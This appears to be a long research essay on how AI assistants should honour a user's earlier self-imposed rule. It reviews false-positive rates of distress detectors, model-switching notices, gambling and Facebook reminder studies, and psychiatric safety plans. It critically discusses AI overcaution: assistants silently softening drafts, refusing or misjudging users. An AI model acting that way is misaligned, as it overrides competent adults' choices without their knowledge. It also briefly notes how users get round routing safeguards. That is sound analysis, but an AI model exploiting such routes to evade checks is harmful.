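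Suppose a user types "I'll kill her if she's late again" about her sister on Tuesday, and a summary records it as a threat. On Thursday she asks for help finding her sister's hotel so she can send flowers. ChatGPT might refuse, and she would not know why. OpenAI intends the summaries to be factual and reserves them for rare cases, so a remark like this might never produce one, but she has no way to check whether it did.

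### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag the wrong people if the state it looks for is rare. In a hypothetical example, an assistant receives a million messages, 1,000 of them from people in the target state. The detector correctly flags 90% of these, or 900 messages, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990. About 8% of the 10,890 flags are correct, so the assistant needlessly alters its help for about eleven messages for every one it flags correctly.

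The result changes a lot with the threshold and with how common the state is. Every detection rate in this table is invented, and so are the numbers of people in the target state, except in the third row:

| Case, per million messages | In the target state | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| A stricter threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,000 | 600 | 999 | 38% |
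| The original detector, at OpenAI's estimate for suicidal thoughts | 500 | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| The original detector, looking for a common state | 50,000 | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

The third row uses an estimate from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania is 0.01%, and at that rate fewer than 1% of the same detector's flags would be right. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the relevant conversations, much as a test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

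Those wrong flags may be acceptable when the risk is suicide. A missed message could lead to a death, while a wrong flag might show a few lines about a helpline to someone who is only irritated. The stricter threshold in the second row raises fewer wrong flags, but it misses 400 of the 1,000 people the system was built to find.

Anger is presumably much more common than suicidal thinking, and it must be more common still among people who ask near midnight for cutting messages to relatives. A system that guesses that the user is furious on Thursday will probably be right. But a correct guess about her mood doesn't show what she wants done about it. She may be furious and still have good reason to send the message.

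### What the published tests measure

OpenAI's October 2025 post doesn't give the two rates that the calculation needs: the share of true cases its systems catch and the share of other messages they wrongly flag. Most of its published results are about the quality of the replies. On a set of more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies as compliant with OpenAI's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. On hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compliance rose from 27% to 92%. These results don't measure how often ChatGPT treats a cheerful user as if they were in distress.

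Experts don't fully agree on the right reply either. Clinicians who judged whether replies to sensitive messages were desirable agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time. They were rating replies, not users' moods, but their disagreement means a developer has no perfectly reliable set of correct answers for training or testing the model.

ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to alert parents when a teenager's conversation suggests serious danger, but independent testers found that it missed cases that look obvious. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders explicitly on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents, and no parent account received an alert. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published the findings in October 2026 in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

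Those sessions lasted up to an hour, according to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for three hours before alerts can arrive. The testers said this applied to some of their accounts but not all. In broader testing, they got four alerts, all from accounts with longer histories. When no alert arrives, the system may still have detected the danger but failed to notify anybody.

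The testers' other result is harder to blame on account settings. Across the mental health conditions they tested, ChatGPT failed to point the teenager to crisis help on more than a quarter of the occasions when it should have. This is only a rough guide to how often the model misses distress, since it may have detected the distress without making a referral. The result doesn't measure false alarms. Together with the complaints about Dungeons & Dragons, it suggests that OpenAI's safety systems have both overreacted and underreacted, although these were different products a year apart.

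None of these tests covers everyday anger or intoxication, the states that matter most for the message to the sister. Drunkenness seems especially hard to detect from text, because people who are tired, dyslexic, writing in a second language or typing while walking also make typos and ramble. A developer who wanted to soften messages from drunk users would need to test the detector on these groups and report how many sober people it flagged.

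### Why hidden errors stay uncorrected

Suppose the user wasn't furious on Thursday. She had thought about the message for four days, decided that her sister needed to hear something blunt, and happened to sit down to write at 11:40 pm. The assistant wrongly guesses that she's angry and gives her the soft draft. She can't correct the guess because the assistant never told her about it. She may conclude that it's bad at writing blunt messages, or that her request was unclear.

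The developer learns nothing useful either. If the user rewrites the message herself, the assistant has no record of a false alarm. If she gives the draft a thumbs-down, the developer can't tell why. If she gives up and sends the soft version, the developer might even count it as a success, since an apparently angry user sent a gentle message. Relying on such evidence could make the developer more confident in a detector that was wrong about the user.

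Anthropic tells users about a different sort of routing. Its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models pass certain requests, mostly about cybersecurity and biology, to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do next. Anthropic concedes that the checks produce false positives. Knowing that a switch has happened lets users report these errors, which Anthropic asks them to do so that it can narrow the safeguards.

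A notice also helps people get around the safeguard. Anthropic tells users that editing the earlier message often helps when they want to go back to the original model. Someone in a suicidal crisis could do the same, and might also be hurt to read that a machine had flagged her. These are real reasons not to disclose some flags, or at least to word the notice carefully. They are much weaker when someone is writing a sharp text to a sister, since the assistant could ask whether she wants the blunt version.

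## What reminders of goals and limits do to people's choices

On Thursday night the user can read her own rule, tap "Write it now" and still get the hurtful message, so the reminder design helps her only if seeing an earlier statement sometimes changes what people choose. Researchers have tested this mostly on gamblers and on people who want to spend less time on Facebook. Reminders worked well in small laboratory studies of gambling, but four kinds of pop-up message on real gambling sites in Denmark had no measurable effect.

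### Four ways a reminder could work

She may have forgotten the rule. Someone absorbed in a quarrel may not think of a sentence she typed four days ago, and a reminder brings it back to mind. Or she may remember it but feel uncomfortable seeing it next to a request that contradicts it. She may also feel accountable, because the assistant has kept a record of what she said and is waiting for her answer. The words may even hardly matter, and she may calm down a little in the time it takes to read them and reply.

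The best design depends on why reminders work. If people simply forget, a one-sentence reminder is enough. If reminders work by making people feel accountable, users have to care about the assistant's opinion. If they work by delaying the choice, the assistant could make everyone wait a few minutes before sending an angry message, without remembering anything about them. Most experiments combine two or more of these mechanisms, which makes it hard to tell which one affected people's choices.

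### Gamblers and the limits they set

Gambling research comes closest to the situation on Thursday. A player decides before starting how much she is willing to lose, then reaches that limit while absorbed in the game and wanting to go on. She can usually keep playing after reading a reminder of her limit, whereas some psychiatric patients have crisis plans that let other people act on what the patients wrote when they were well.

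In *Pop-up messages, dissociation, and craving*, Stewart and Wohl (2012) had 59 people play a slot machine and randomly chose some of them to get a pop-up about the limit they had set. Those players were significantly more likely to keep to their limit. Stewart and Wohl also looked at dissociation, which here means becoming so absorbed in the game that one loses track of time and surroundings. Dissociation helped explain why players with more symptoms of problem gambling broke their limits, but only among those who got no reminder. We would expect this if the pop-up worked by reminding players of a limit they had forgotten.

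In *Facilitating Responsible Gambling*, Wohl, Gainsbury and colleagues (2012) ran a similar experiment with 72 students in a virtual-reality casino. The researchers gave each student 80 credits worth $20 and said that leftover credits could be exchanged for money. Before playing, about half the students watched an animation that explained how slot machines work and why it's sensible to set a limit. The others watched a neutral video. Everyone then chose a limit, and about half of them got a pop-up when they reached it.

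Among students who had watched the neutral video, 94.1% of those who got the pop-up kept to their limit, compared with 61.1% of those who didn't. In groups this small, that works out at 16 people out of 17 against 11 out of 18. The animation alone did just as well as the pop-up alone, and students who got both reached 95%. (The paper also gives 97% for everyone who got the pop-up, which can't be right if the two groups scored 94.1% and 95%.)

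Students who got the pop-up also agreed more strongly that they had noticed when they hit their limit (5.81 versus 4.71 on a seven-point scale). Some of the other students had apparently lost track, which again fits the idea that people forget their goals.

But these students got more than a reminder. The game stopped, and they had to choose whether to go on. Whatever they chose, a second pop-up instructed them to tell the experimenter, and they had to fill in questionnaires before they could continue. The comparison group did none of this while playing. An assistant on a phone at 11:40 pm can supply only the reminder, and the experiment can't separate its effect from the effects of having to admit to someone that you want to break your limit and then wait.

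When the students who saw the animation reached their limit, nothing interrupted them. What they had learned beforehand seems to have lasted through the session. It may therefore be worth helping the user think through her rule on Sunday, as well as quoting it on Thursday. However, the students had few or no gambling problems and were playing with the laboratory's money, so keeping to a limit was probably easier for them than for most people who need one.

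### Messages people don't take in

A reminder can't bring a goal back to mind if the person doesn't read it, and people are much more likely to take in a pop-up than a fixed sign. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment with 92 students in which 83% could recall the content of a pop-up, compared with 15.6% for a static message on the machine.

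People remember reminders less well when they get several. In the randomised trial *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, online gamblers saw four pop-ups in a session. Of those whose messages prompted them to assess their own play, 77% could correctly recall one message afterwards and 32% could recall a second. Of those who got informative messages, 35% could recall one and 12% a second. A control group closed its fourth pop-up after 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.5 seconds for its first, while the other two groups kept reading for about as long as before.

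These figures measure only attention, since people can recall a message without having acted on it. They are a small reason to add a question about what the user wants now after the quoted rule, because gamblers more easily remembered messages that made them think about themselves. An assistant has an advantage over a slot machine because it can put the reminder exactly where she is looking for her draft. She will almost certainly read it the first time, but by the tenth angry night she may tap "Write it now" without reading anything.

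### From the laboratory to real gambling sites

Norway's state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, sends players a message once they have used more than 80% of the monthly loss limit they set. Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2018), in *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior*, studied 7,884 players who got at least one of these messages in early 2017. These players significantly reduced the amount they gambled compared with similar players who hadn't received a message.

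This is encouraging, because these were real gamblers with their own money and limits. But the company didn't send the messages at random, and matching players can only make the groups alike in ways the researchers measured. A player who has nearly reached her limit may have had an unusually bad month and might have cut back without any message. She also has less left to lose before she reaches it.

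Messages that don't mention a personal limit seem to have less effect. Auer and colleagues describe earlier research on a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 slot games in a row. Five players stopped at that point before the company introduced the pop-up, and 45 did afterwards, out of about 10,000 playing sessions that got that far in each period. More than 99% of players still carried on after seeing the pop-up. A rewritten message, which compared players with others and invited them to assess themselves, raised the share who stopped from 0.67% to 1.39%.

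The largest randomised test was even more disappointing. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-Up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023) covers two experiments with 14,153 customers of two online gambling companies. One pop-up appeared after an hour of continuous play and showed how much the player had bet, won and lost. Others gave tips on healthy gambling, warned players whose activity was high and had recently risen sharply, or summarised the past fortnight's wins and losses.

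None of the messages significantly changed how much people bet, how long they played or how many bets they placed. The quarter of players who had been betting the most didn't respond either. The authority says this is partly because gambling companies fill their sites with information and design them to hold attention, so players are unlikely to take much notice of an occasional message that they can easily dismiss.

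Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of responsible gambling pop-up messages on gambling behaviors and cognitions*, had pooled the earlier research and concluded that pop-ups have moderate effects in the short term. The Danish results came out later and are hard to square with that, unless the details of the message and the setting matter a great deal. They differed in nearly every respect from the virtual casino:

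| | Virtual casino | Danish gambling sites |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the message | The player has reached the limit she set | Recent activity, general tips or a warning |
| What the player had to do | Decide, tell the experimenter and fill in questionnaires | Click the message away, or just wait for the game to load |
| Money at stake | Credits from the laboratory | Her own |
| Players | Students with few or no gambling problems | Customers of two gambling companies |
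| Length | One session | Five to eight weeks |
| Measure of success | Staying within the limit | Betting less overall |

None of the Danish pop-ups mentioned a limit that the player had set, so the experiments don't test reminders of earlier statements. They do make it hard to believe that facts and advice alone will change much.

Familiarity may have weakened the Danish messages too. Both companies had been showing players the hourly summary before the experiments began, because their industry's code of conduct required it. The control group stopped getting it and didn't gamble significantly more. The reminder in the virtual casino was new, but Wohl and colleagues warn that players may become desensitized to a pop-up they see repeatedly.

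Part of the gap could also come from how success is measured. A player who stops at her limit on Monday and plays again on Tuesday has kept to her limit but may not bet less over the month. For the message to the sister, keeping to the limit is the better measure, because Sunday's rule covers only one night. If the user reads the reminder on Thursday, leaves the message alone and sends something just as blunt on Friday afternoon, she has still done what she meant to do.

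### Reminding people why they opened Facebook

*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues, 2020) tested goal reminders on 58 Oxford students, recruited through a call for people who were often distracted by Facebook. For two weeks, one group had to type in why they were opening the site. One to three minutes later, a banner showed them what they had typed and slowly spread across the screen until they pressed a snooze button. A second group used Facebook without its newsfeed, and a control group got a white background. The researchers logged each student's use for the two weeks before, during and after the changes.

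With the goal reminders, median daily time on Facebook fell from 27 minutes 14 seconds to 15 minutes 5 seconds. The median number of daily visits dropped from 29.4 to 10.6 and stayed down after the reminders ended. Students without a newsfeed made shorter visits, averaging 56 seconds instead of 72, but didn't spend significantly less time on the site each day. These changes are large, but only 47 students had usable logs, about 15 of them in the reminder group, and Lyngs and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

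The students' comments suggest that the reminders worked in more than one way. One said the banner "sort of snaps you out of that trance", which sounds like remembering a forgotten goal. Another browsed less because "I couldn't justify it", which is closer to discomfort at being inconsistent. Others used Facebook less because the reminders annoyed them. They complained especially about the banner getting in the way when they only wanted to message a friend, and some typed nonsense or rude answers into the site's prompt for their goal.

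Some of the time students stopped spending on Facebook on their laptops probably moved to their phones. In the reminder group, 86% said the change had affected how they used Facebook on their phone compared with their laptop, as did 57% of those without a newsfeed and 6% of the control group. The software logged only laptop use, so the recorded drop probably overstates how much less they used Facebook overall. Several students liked this arrangement because it kept them from scrolling while they worked and left the phone for messages.

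On Thursday, the user can get around a reminder in a similar way by writing to her sister herself in her messaging app. A developer who counted only the messages the assistant drafted might conclude that the reminder had worked.

The Facebook study has a more basic limitation as evidence about anger. The students had typed their goals only minutes earlier, and little had happened to them since. A student who types "reply to messages" and drifts into the newsfeed probably still wants to reply to her messages. The user who is furious on Thursday may no longer want what she wanted on Sunday. Lyngs and colleagues showed that reminders can help people who have lost sight of a goal, but it is harder to persuade someone who no longer wants it.

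The study also doesn't show how reminders compare with silent adjustment. Removing the newsfeed changed what Facebook gave the students, but they knew about it because they had installed the software themselves and saw a pop-up when the changes began.

### Goals people write themselves

Another advantage of Sunday's rule is that the user wrote it. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with 470 American adults. Everyone wrote a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals based on it, while the others copied out word for word three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections.

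The AI's goals were better by the usual standards of being specific and measurable. An AI judge gave them an average of 4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves, and human raters also preferred the AI's goals in a smaller sample. But people with AI-written goals felt much less ownership of them and were less committed to them. Two weeks later, 332 participants answered a second survey. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. People who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately.

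The gap is large, but people reported their own actions, and a single step towards a goal counted as acting on it. Chi and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which people had no say in the wording, whereas someone who edits an AI's suggestion might feel that the result is hers. In the researchers' analysis, the sense of ownership accounted for only about a third of the difference in action, so the effort of thinking up the goals may have helped in other ways.

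This experiment doesn't test the reminder design directly, because participants received no reminders of their goals before the second survey. But it suggests that a helpful assistant could easily make the mistake of rewording a user's rule. When she writes her rule on Sunday, the assistant might offer a tidier version, such as "No messages to your sister between 9 pm and 9 am when you are upset." The software could apply that version more easily, but she might care less about keeping it. It would be safer for the assistant to keep her wording and ask her about anything unclear.

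People who doubt that they can keep a rule may be the most likely to want an assistant to write it for them, but they may also lose the most from that help. Chi and colleagues found that AI authorship reduced the sense of ownership about 55% more among people with low confidence in their general abilities than among people with high confidence.

Chi and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and Song in which people completed more daily tasks when they got reminders recorded in their own voice instead of generic alerts. This supports quoting the user's exact words, at least for tasks she still wants to do.

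### Discomfort and accountability

In hypocrisy-induction experiments, psychologists try to make people uncomfortable about being inconsistent. They get people to speak up for a behaviour, such as saving water, and then to recall times when they didn't do it themselves. The psychologists expect people to change their behaviour to feel consistent again.

Quoting Sunday's rule on Thursday sets up a similar clash, but the user can easily resolve it by deciding that she was being dramatic on Sunday, dropping the rule and sending the message. She told only an assistant about the rule, so she can take it back without embarrassing herself in front of anyone. Some people will also resent being quoted, like the participants in the flossing study who felt that a chatbot was "guilt-tripping" them by repeating their words. The gambling and Facebook experiments don't isolate this kind of discomfort, so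 they can't show whether it helps.

Further evidence on accountability to an AI is mixed. Chi and colleagues describe another 2026 trial, by Schimpf and colleagues, in which an AI coach helped people set career goals. After two weeks, those people had made more progress than people who got no support, but no more than people who had answered a matching written questionnaire. The coach made them feel more accountable, but that doesn't seem to have led to more progress than the questionnaire did.

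In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that works much like a reminder. For two weeks, it asked 12 graduate students about their plans each morning and followed up in the evening. If a student planned to write part of a literature review, the chatbot might ask at the end of the day whether it was finished. Students often reported back on what they had done, and 10 of the 12 took up at least one of its suggestions. But ignoring its messages was also one of the most common things they did, averaging 24% of the coded turns in each conversation.

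Abbas and colleagues had no control group, so they can't show whether the evening questions helped students get anything done. The ignored messages suggest that students felt little obligation to reply. In the virtual casino, by contrast, students had to tell a person that they wanted to go past their limit. If having to tell a person produced much of the effect there, an assistant that quotes the rule the user set on Sunday will have a weaker effect.

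### How much the pause matters

Reading a reminder takes a few seconds, but the experiments offer little reason to think that a short pause does much by itself. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a study by Cloutier and colleagues that compared breaks in play with warning messages among 40 students who had scored high on a test of the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence a game of chance. The messages corrected more of the students' mistaken beliefs than the breaks did, but neither had a detectable effect on how the students gambled as a group.

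Forty people are too few to rule out a modest effect. A break in a slot game is also quite different from a pause before sending an angry message, because anger at a sister may take hours to fade. The user seems to know this, since her rule is to wait a night. A reminder can help if she then chooses to wait overnight, but the time she spends reading it is probably too short to matter.

### When reminders provoke resistance

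*Reactance* is the resistance people show when they feel something threatens their freedom to choose. It could make a reminder backfire. The user might read "Don't let me send anything the same night", feel the assistant is telling her what to do, and want to send the message even more.

Annoyance alone doesn't show this. The Facebook reminders irritated many students, who still used the site less on their laptops. However, Lyngs and colleagues found that how people received these tools depended a lot on whether they felt they had chosen them freely. This favours a reminder that the user requested, although when it appears she may not feel much like the person who requested it.

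Stewart and Wohl came closer to testing for a backfire. They checked whether stopping the game made players crave it more, and found that it didn't. Players who reach a limit they set themselves may be less inclined to rebel than someone with a grievance against her sister, but the result counts against the worry that any interruption makes people want the thing more.

Repeated questions look riskier. In a randomised trial, people spent four days thinking about their careers, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions in a survey. Those who used the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. To find out why, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 turns of conversation from the trial and an earlier study. The survey asked people to make each decision once, but the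 chatbot asked again when they hesitated. The people it pressed most reported the most doubt at the end.

Nepal and colleagues suspect that the pressure caused the doubt, but they didn't assign the pressure at random. People who already doubt their plans will hesitate more often, and the chatbot will then ask them more often. The study also measured doubt rather than reactance, and it was about choosing a career, where doubt may be reasonable.

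It's still a good reason for an assistant to ask only once. "Do you want to leave this until tomorrow, or should I write it now?" is a request for a decision. If she says "write it now" and the assistant replies "Are you sure? You said you regret these messages", it has started to argue with her. She may also not answer, and taking her silence as a reason to ask again would repeat the career chatbot's mistake. If the assistant waits, she can still choose either option.

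### Testing the two designs against each other

None of these experiments compares a reminder with a silent adjustment. A useful comparison would start with people who had given an assistant a rule like Sunday's. When one of them asked for an angry message, the assistant would randomly quote the rule, soften the draft and say so, soften it without saying so, or write exactly what the person asked for. Including the openly softened draft would help researchers tell whether people object to the gentler wording or to the secrecy.

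To run the secret version, the researchers would have to tell participants beforehand that the study might involve deception, and people who expect deception will probably read their drafts more carefully than usual. They would also need to find out about messages participants wrote without the assistant, or they would repeat the problem with the phones in the Facebook study.

They would then have to decide what counts as a good result. Angry messages are easy to count, but the sender will stand by some of them. It would be better to ask her the next day, and again a few weeks later, whether she was glad about what she had sent or held back. Secretly softening her drafts might well reduce the number of cruel messages but still leave her annoyed that her sister never heard about the unpaid money.

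## Plans written when well for use in a crisis

Psychiatric patients were writing instructions for their future selves long before people could give such instructions to a chatbot. Some of these documents only give the patient something to reread, like a reminder. Others let clinicians act on what the patient wrote even while she objects, which is closer to telling an assistant "Don't let me send anything". Several have done better in trials than the Danish gambling pop-ups, but it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from patients rereading their own words.

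### The Stanley-Brown safety plan

A *safety plan* is a short list of things a person can do when she feels suicidal. Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the standard version. The patient writes it with a clinician, in her own words, and *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings* (2026) sets out its six steps:

1. Warning signs that a crisis is coming
2. Things she can do by herself to take her mind off it
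3. People and places that could distract her
4. Friends and relatives she can ask for help
5. Professionals and services she can contact
6. Ways to keep lethal means out of her reach

Some plans also list her reasons for living. In a crisis, she starts with the first step and moves to the next if it doesn't help, though she should go straight to professional help if she is in immediate danger. She has to notice the crisis herself, so the plan begins with her warning signs. She carries out the sixth step in advance, so it can protect her even if she never looks at the plan again.

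Safety plans largely replaced no-suicide contracts, in which patients promised their doctor not to harm themselves and to seek help in a crisis. According to *Safety Planning*, there is no evidence that these contracts reduce suicidal behaviour, and they may do harm. Patients can feel coerced, or hide suicidal thoughts because they don't want to disappoint the doctor by breaking a promise.

Sunday's rule about the sister looks more like the contract than the plan, because it forbids something without giving the user anything to do instead. If the assistant had asked her on Sunday what usually calms her down, it could suggest that on Thursday when it quotes the rule. It should also avoid sounding disappointed, because a user who feels caught breaking a promise can just tell the assistant that she isn't angry.

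### Results in emergency departments and after jail

*Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,640 patients who had come to the emergency departments of nine US veterans' hospitals with suicide-related concerns. At five of the hospitals, 1,186 patients wrote a safety plan and got follow-up phone calls, while 454 patients at the other four got usual care. Over the next six months, 3.03% of the patients who got plans and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of those who got usual care. The patients with plans and calls also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

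That is a large difference, but the patients being compared went to different hospitals, so other differences between the hospitals may explain some of it. The review *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls this study a randomised trial, but it was a cohort comparison. The same review cites a pooled estimate that safety planning cuts adults' risk of suicidal behaviour by 43% (95% confidence interval 20% to 59%). It also describes a trial in eight emergency departments, where more screening and safety planning together reduced suicides and suicide-related healthcare visits by 43%.

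An earlier trial with nearly 1,400 patients combined screening, guidance on safety planning and phone calls. Brown University (2017) reported that patients who got the package made 30% fewer suicide attempts in total than those who got standard care.

The strongest single test is a randomised trial of people leaving jail. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent in the previous month. They analysed the 655 who were released. Both groups got a year of monitoring and emergency referrals. One group also wrote a safety plan in jail with a clinician, who phoned them after release.

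People with plans had an average of 1.82 suicide events a year, 42% fewer than the 3.11 in the other group. These events were attempts, preparations, suicide-related hospital stays and deaths. The rate of attempts fell by 55%. Three people died by suicide, too few to show whether the plans prevented deaths.

Weinstock and colleagues conclude that the plans mostly reduced repeated suicide events among people who had many of them. About 45% of the people with plans had no suicide event, almost the same as the 47% without plans. But 3.5% of the people with plans had ten or more events, compared with 8.6% of the others. The plans didn't noticeably delay the first event.

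A reminder that someone sees many times may also be best judged by its effect over time. The user might send the cruel message on Thursday anyway but send fewer cruel messages over the year. A developer who checked only whether the first reminder worked could miss that.

### The written plan or the phone calls?

An assistant can show someone a document much more easily than it can supply a clinician who knows her, so it would be useful to know whether the document helps on its own. The adult trials don't settle this. In the jail trial, the clinician who helped write the plan also called the person to discuss current risk, review the plan and help with finding services.

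The researchers aimed for at least four calls per person, but only 27% of people completed that many. The average was 2.36, and 86% took part in at least one. The benefit therefore didn't require most people to complete four calls, but even one or two from a familiar clinician might matter a great deal to someone just out of jail.

Weinstock and colleagues tested three explanations for the benefit. People's knowledge of strategies like those in the plan, and their confidence in using them, accounted for 9.2% of the effect on suicide events. A sense of belonging accounted for 5.3%, and use of outpatient treatment for none of it. Together the three explained only about 10%. The researchers didn't test whether taking out the plan in a crisis explained the benefit, so the trial provides little direct evidence that rereading it helped.

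Other research suggests that human contact matters. The review *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* (2026) reports that safety planning generally worked better with phone calls or other continuing care than alone. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled research on safety planning as a standalone treatment and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. However, it pooled only five studies, with a moderate to high risk of bias, and adults may respond differently. Testing directly whether calls help would require a trial that randomly gave some patients the plan alone and others the plan with calls.

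An assistant that only quotes her own words back to her on Thursday offers something closer to the plan without the calls, which has weaker evidence behind it. It could message her on Friday morning to ask how things went, but that wouldn't be equivalent to a call from a trained clinician. The graduate students who got evening check-ins from a chatbot often ignored them.

### Safety plans on a phone

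Digital versions make the plan easier to carry and change. *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits* (2025) describes MeMind, an app that patients set up with a psychiatrist after a suicide attempt. They fill in warning signs, coping strategies, contacts, safe places and reasons to live, and can revise these between crises. In a crisis, they press "Activate Safety Plan" to open what they wrote.

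The study tracks emergency visits for a year, but the researchers couldn't randomly decide who would press the button. People who press it may be in more danger than those who don't, or better at asking for help. Either difference could distort a comparison of the two groups' later visits.

MeMind also depends on the patient to realise that she needs it. People tend to underestimate how much a hot state influences them, so a furious user probably wouldn't press a button to report that she was furious. An assistant has an advantage because it receives her request for the cruel message and can mention her rule without being asked.

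Software can also help with writing the plan. The young adults in *Automated Digital Safety Planning Interventions for Young Adults* (2025) helped researchers design a text-message version that involves no clinician. They needed a conversation rather than one-way messages, questions that would make their answers more specific, and easy ways to edit the plan later. Editing through a text menu might become cumbersome, so the researchers suggest letting people edit on a website as well.

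*Automated Safety Plan Scoring* explores another use, having large language models rate safety plans that patients have already written with clinicians. Clinicians often don't carry out safety planning as intended, and at present only expert observers can give them useful feedback. The AI rates the plan while there is still time to improve it. This may be more useful than stepping in during a crisis, and mistakes are easier to catch before anyone acts on them.

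### When a document lets others overrule a refusal

A safety plan gives nobody power over the patient, but three other documents go further, to different degrees. A *psychiatric advance directive* records the treatment a patient wants if a later crisis leaves her unable to decide. A *joint crisis plan* does the same, but the patient negotiates it with her treatment team. In a *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, the patient agrees in advance that clinicians may admit or treat her against her will.

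The second name comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and keep him there however much he begged, so that he could hear the Sirens' song without going to them.

*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* compares the three kinds of document:

| Document | Who makes it | What it allows if she objects during a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric advance directive | The patient, alone if she wishes | Clinicians can follow her stated preferences if she can't decide for herself. It contains no advance consent to compulsory treatment. |
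| Joint crisis plan | The patient and her treatment team | Clinicians can consult her preferences. Any power to detain her comes from ordinary mental health law. |
| Self-binding directive | The patient and her treatment team | Clinicians can admit or treat her despite her refusal, and she can't revoke the directive in the situation it was written for. |

Few places have clear rules for the third kind. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, and legislators updated the provisions in 2020. German law makes ordinary advance directives binding but does not explicitly provide for self-binding ones.

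A self-binding directive is meant to start treatment early, before the illness does serious damage, but a patient in the early stages may still be capable of making her own decisions. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies the chief obstacle as the difficulty of being sure that she has lost that capacity when clinicians overrule her. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts that clinicians would enforce even though the patient is most likely still legally competent.

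The user on Thursday is in that second position. She is furious, but she can understand what she is asking for and what might follow. An assistant that refused to write the message would be overruling a competent adult because of her earlier instruction. This would be a very minor overruling, since she can still type the message herself, but the assistant has no clinician or court to check its judgement.

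### Why an English trial and a French trial disagreed

Researchers have tested joint crisis plans and advance directives mainly by counting compulsory admissions, in which a hospital detains someone against their will. Two of the main trials had different results.

*Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports the English trial, known as CRIMSON. It had 569 participants with psychotic illness who had been in a psychiatric hospital in the previous two years. Half of them were randomly offered a joint crisis plan. Over 18 months, 18% of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 20% of the control group, and the difference was not significant. Patients who were offered a plan reported slightly better relationships with their clinicians, though.

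*Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment* (Barrett, Waheed and colleagues, 2013) describes plans made over two meetings at least a week apart. At the first, a facilitator showed the patient a menu of things she might include. At the second, the patient settled the contents with her psychiatrist and care coordinator, and could bring a friend or relative. The facilitator contacted her nine months later to ask whether she wanted to change anything.

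*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports the French trial of 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been admitted against their will in the previous year. The researchers gave half of them a directive to fill in and offered them help from peer workers, trained staff who have had mental illness themselves. Over 12 months, 27.0% of that group were compulsorily admitted, compared with 39.9% of the control group.

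In England, 221 of the 285 people offered a plan (78%) finished the process, according to *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness*. In France, 107 of 196 did (55%). How clinicians used the plans may matter more than how many people completed them.

Some English psychiatrists clearly did not want to be involved in these plans. The review *Supported decision‐making interventions in mental healthcare* quotes a patient whose psychiatrist kept his back turned while the facilitator was talking, and another whose psychiatrist refused to let her in, saying "not on my time". Thornicroft and colleagues acknowledge that some sites didn't fully implement the plans.

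A similar plan had worked much better in a smaller English trial, where 13% of people with the plan received compulsory treatment over 15 months, compared with 27% of the control group. *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the difference between the trials largely to clinicians' cooperation. Most of the local teams in the smaller trial knew the facilitator, whereas CRIMSON's facilitators were strangers to the teams there.

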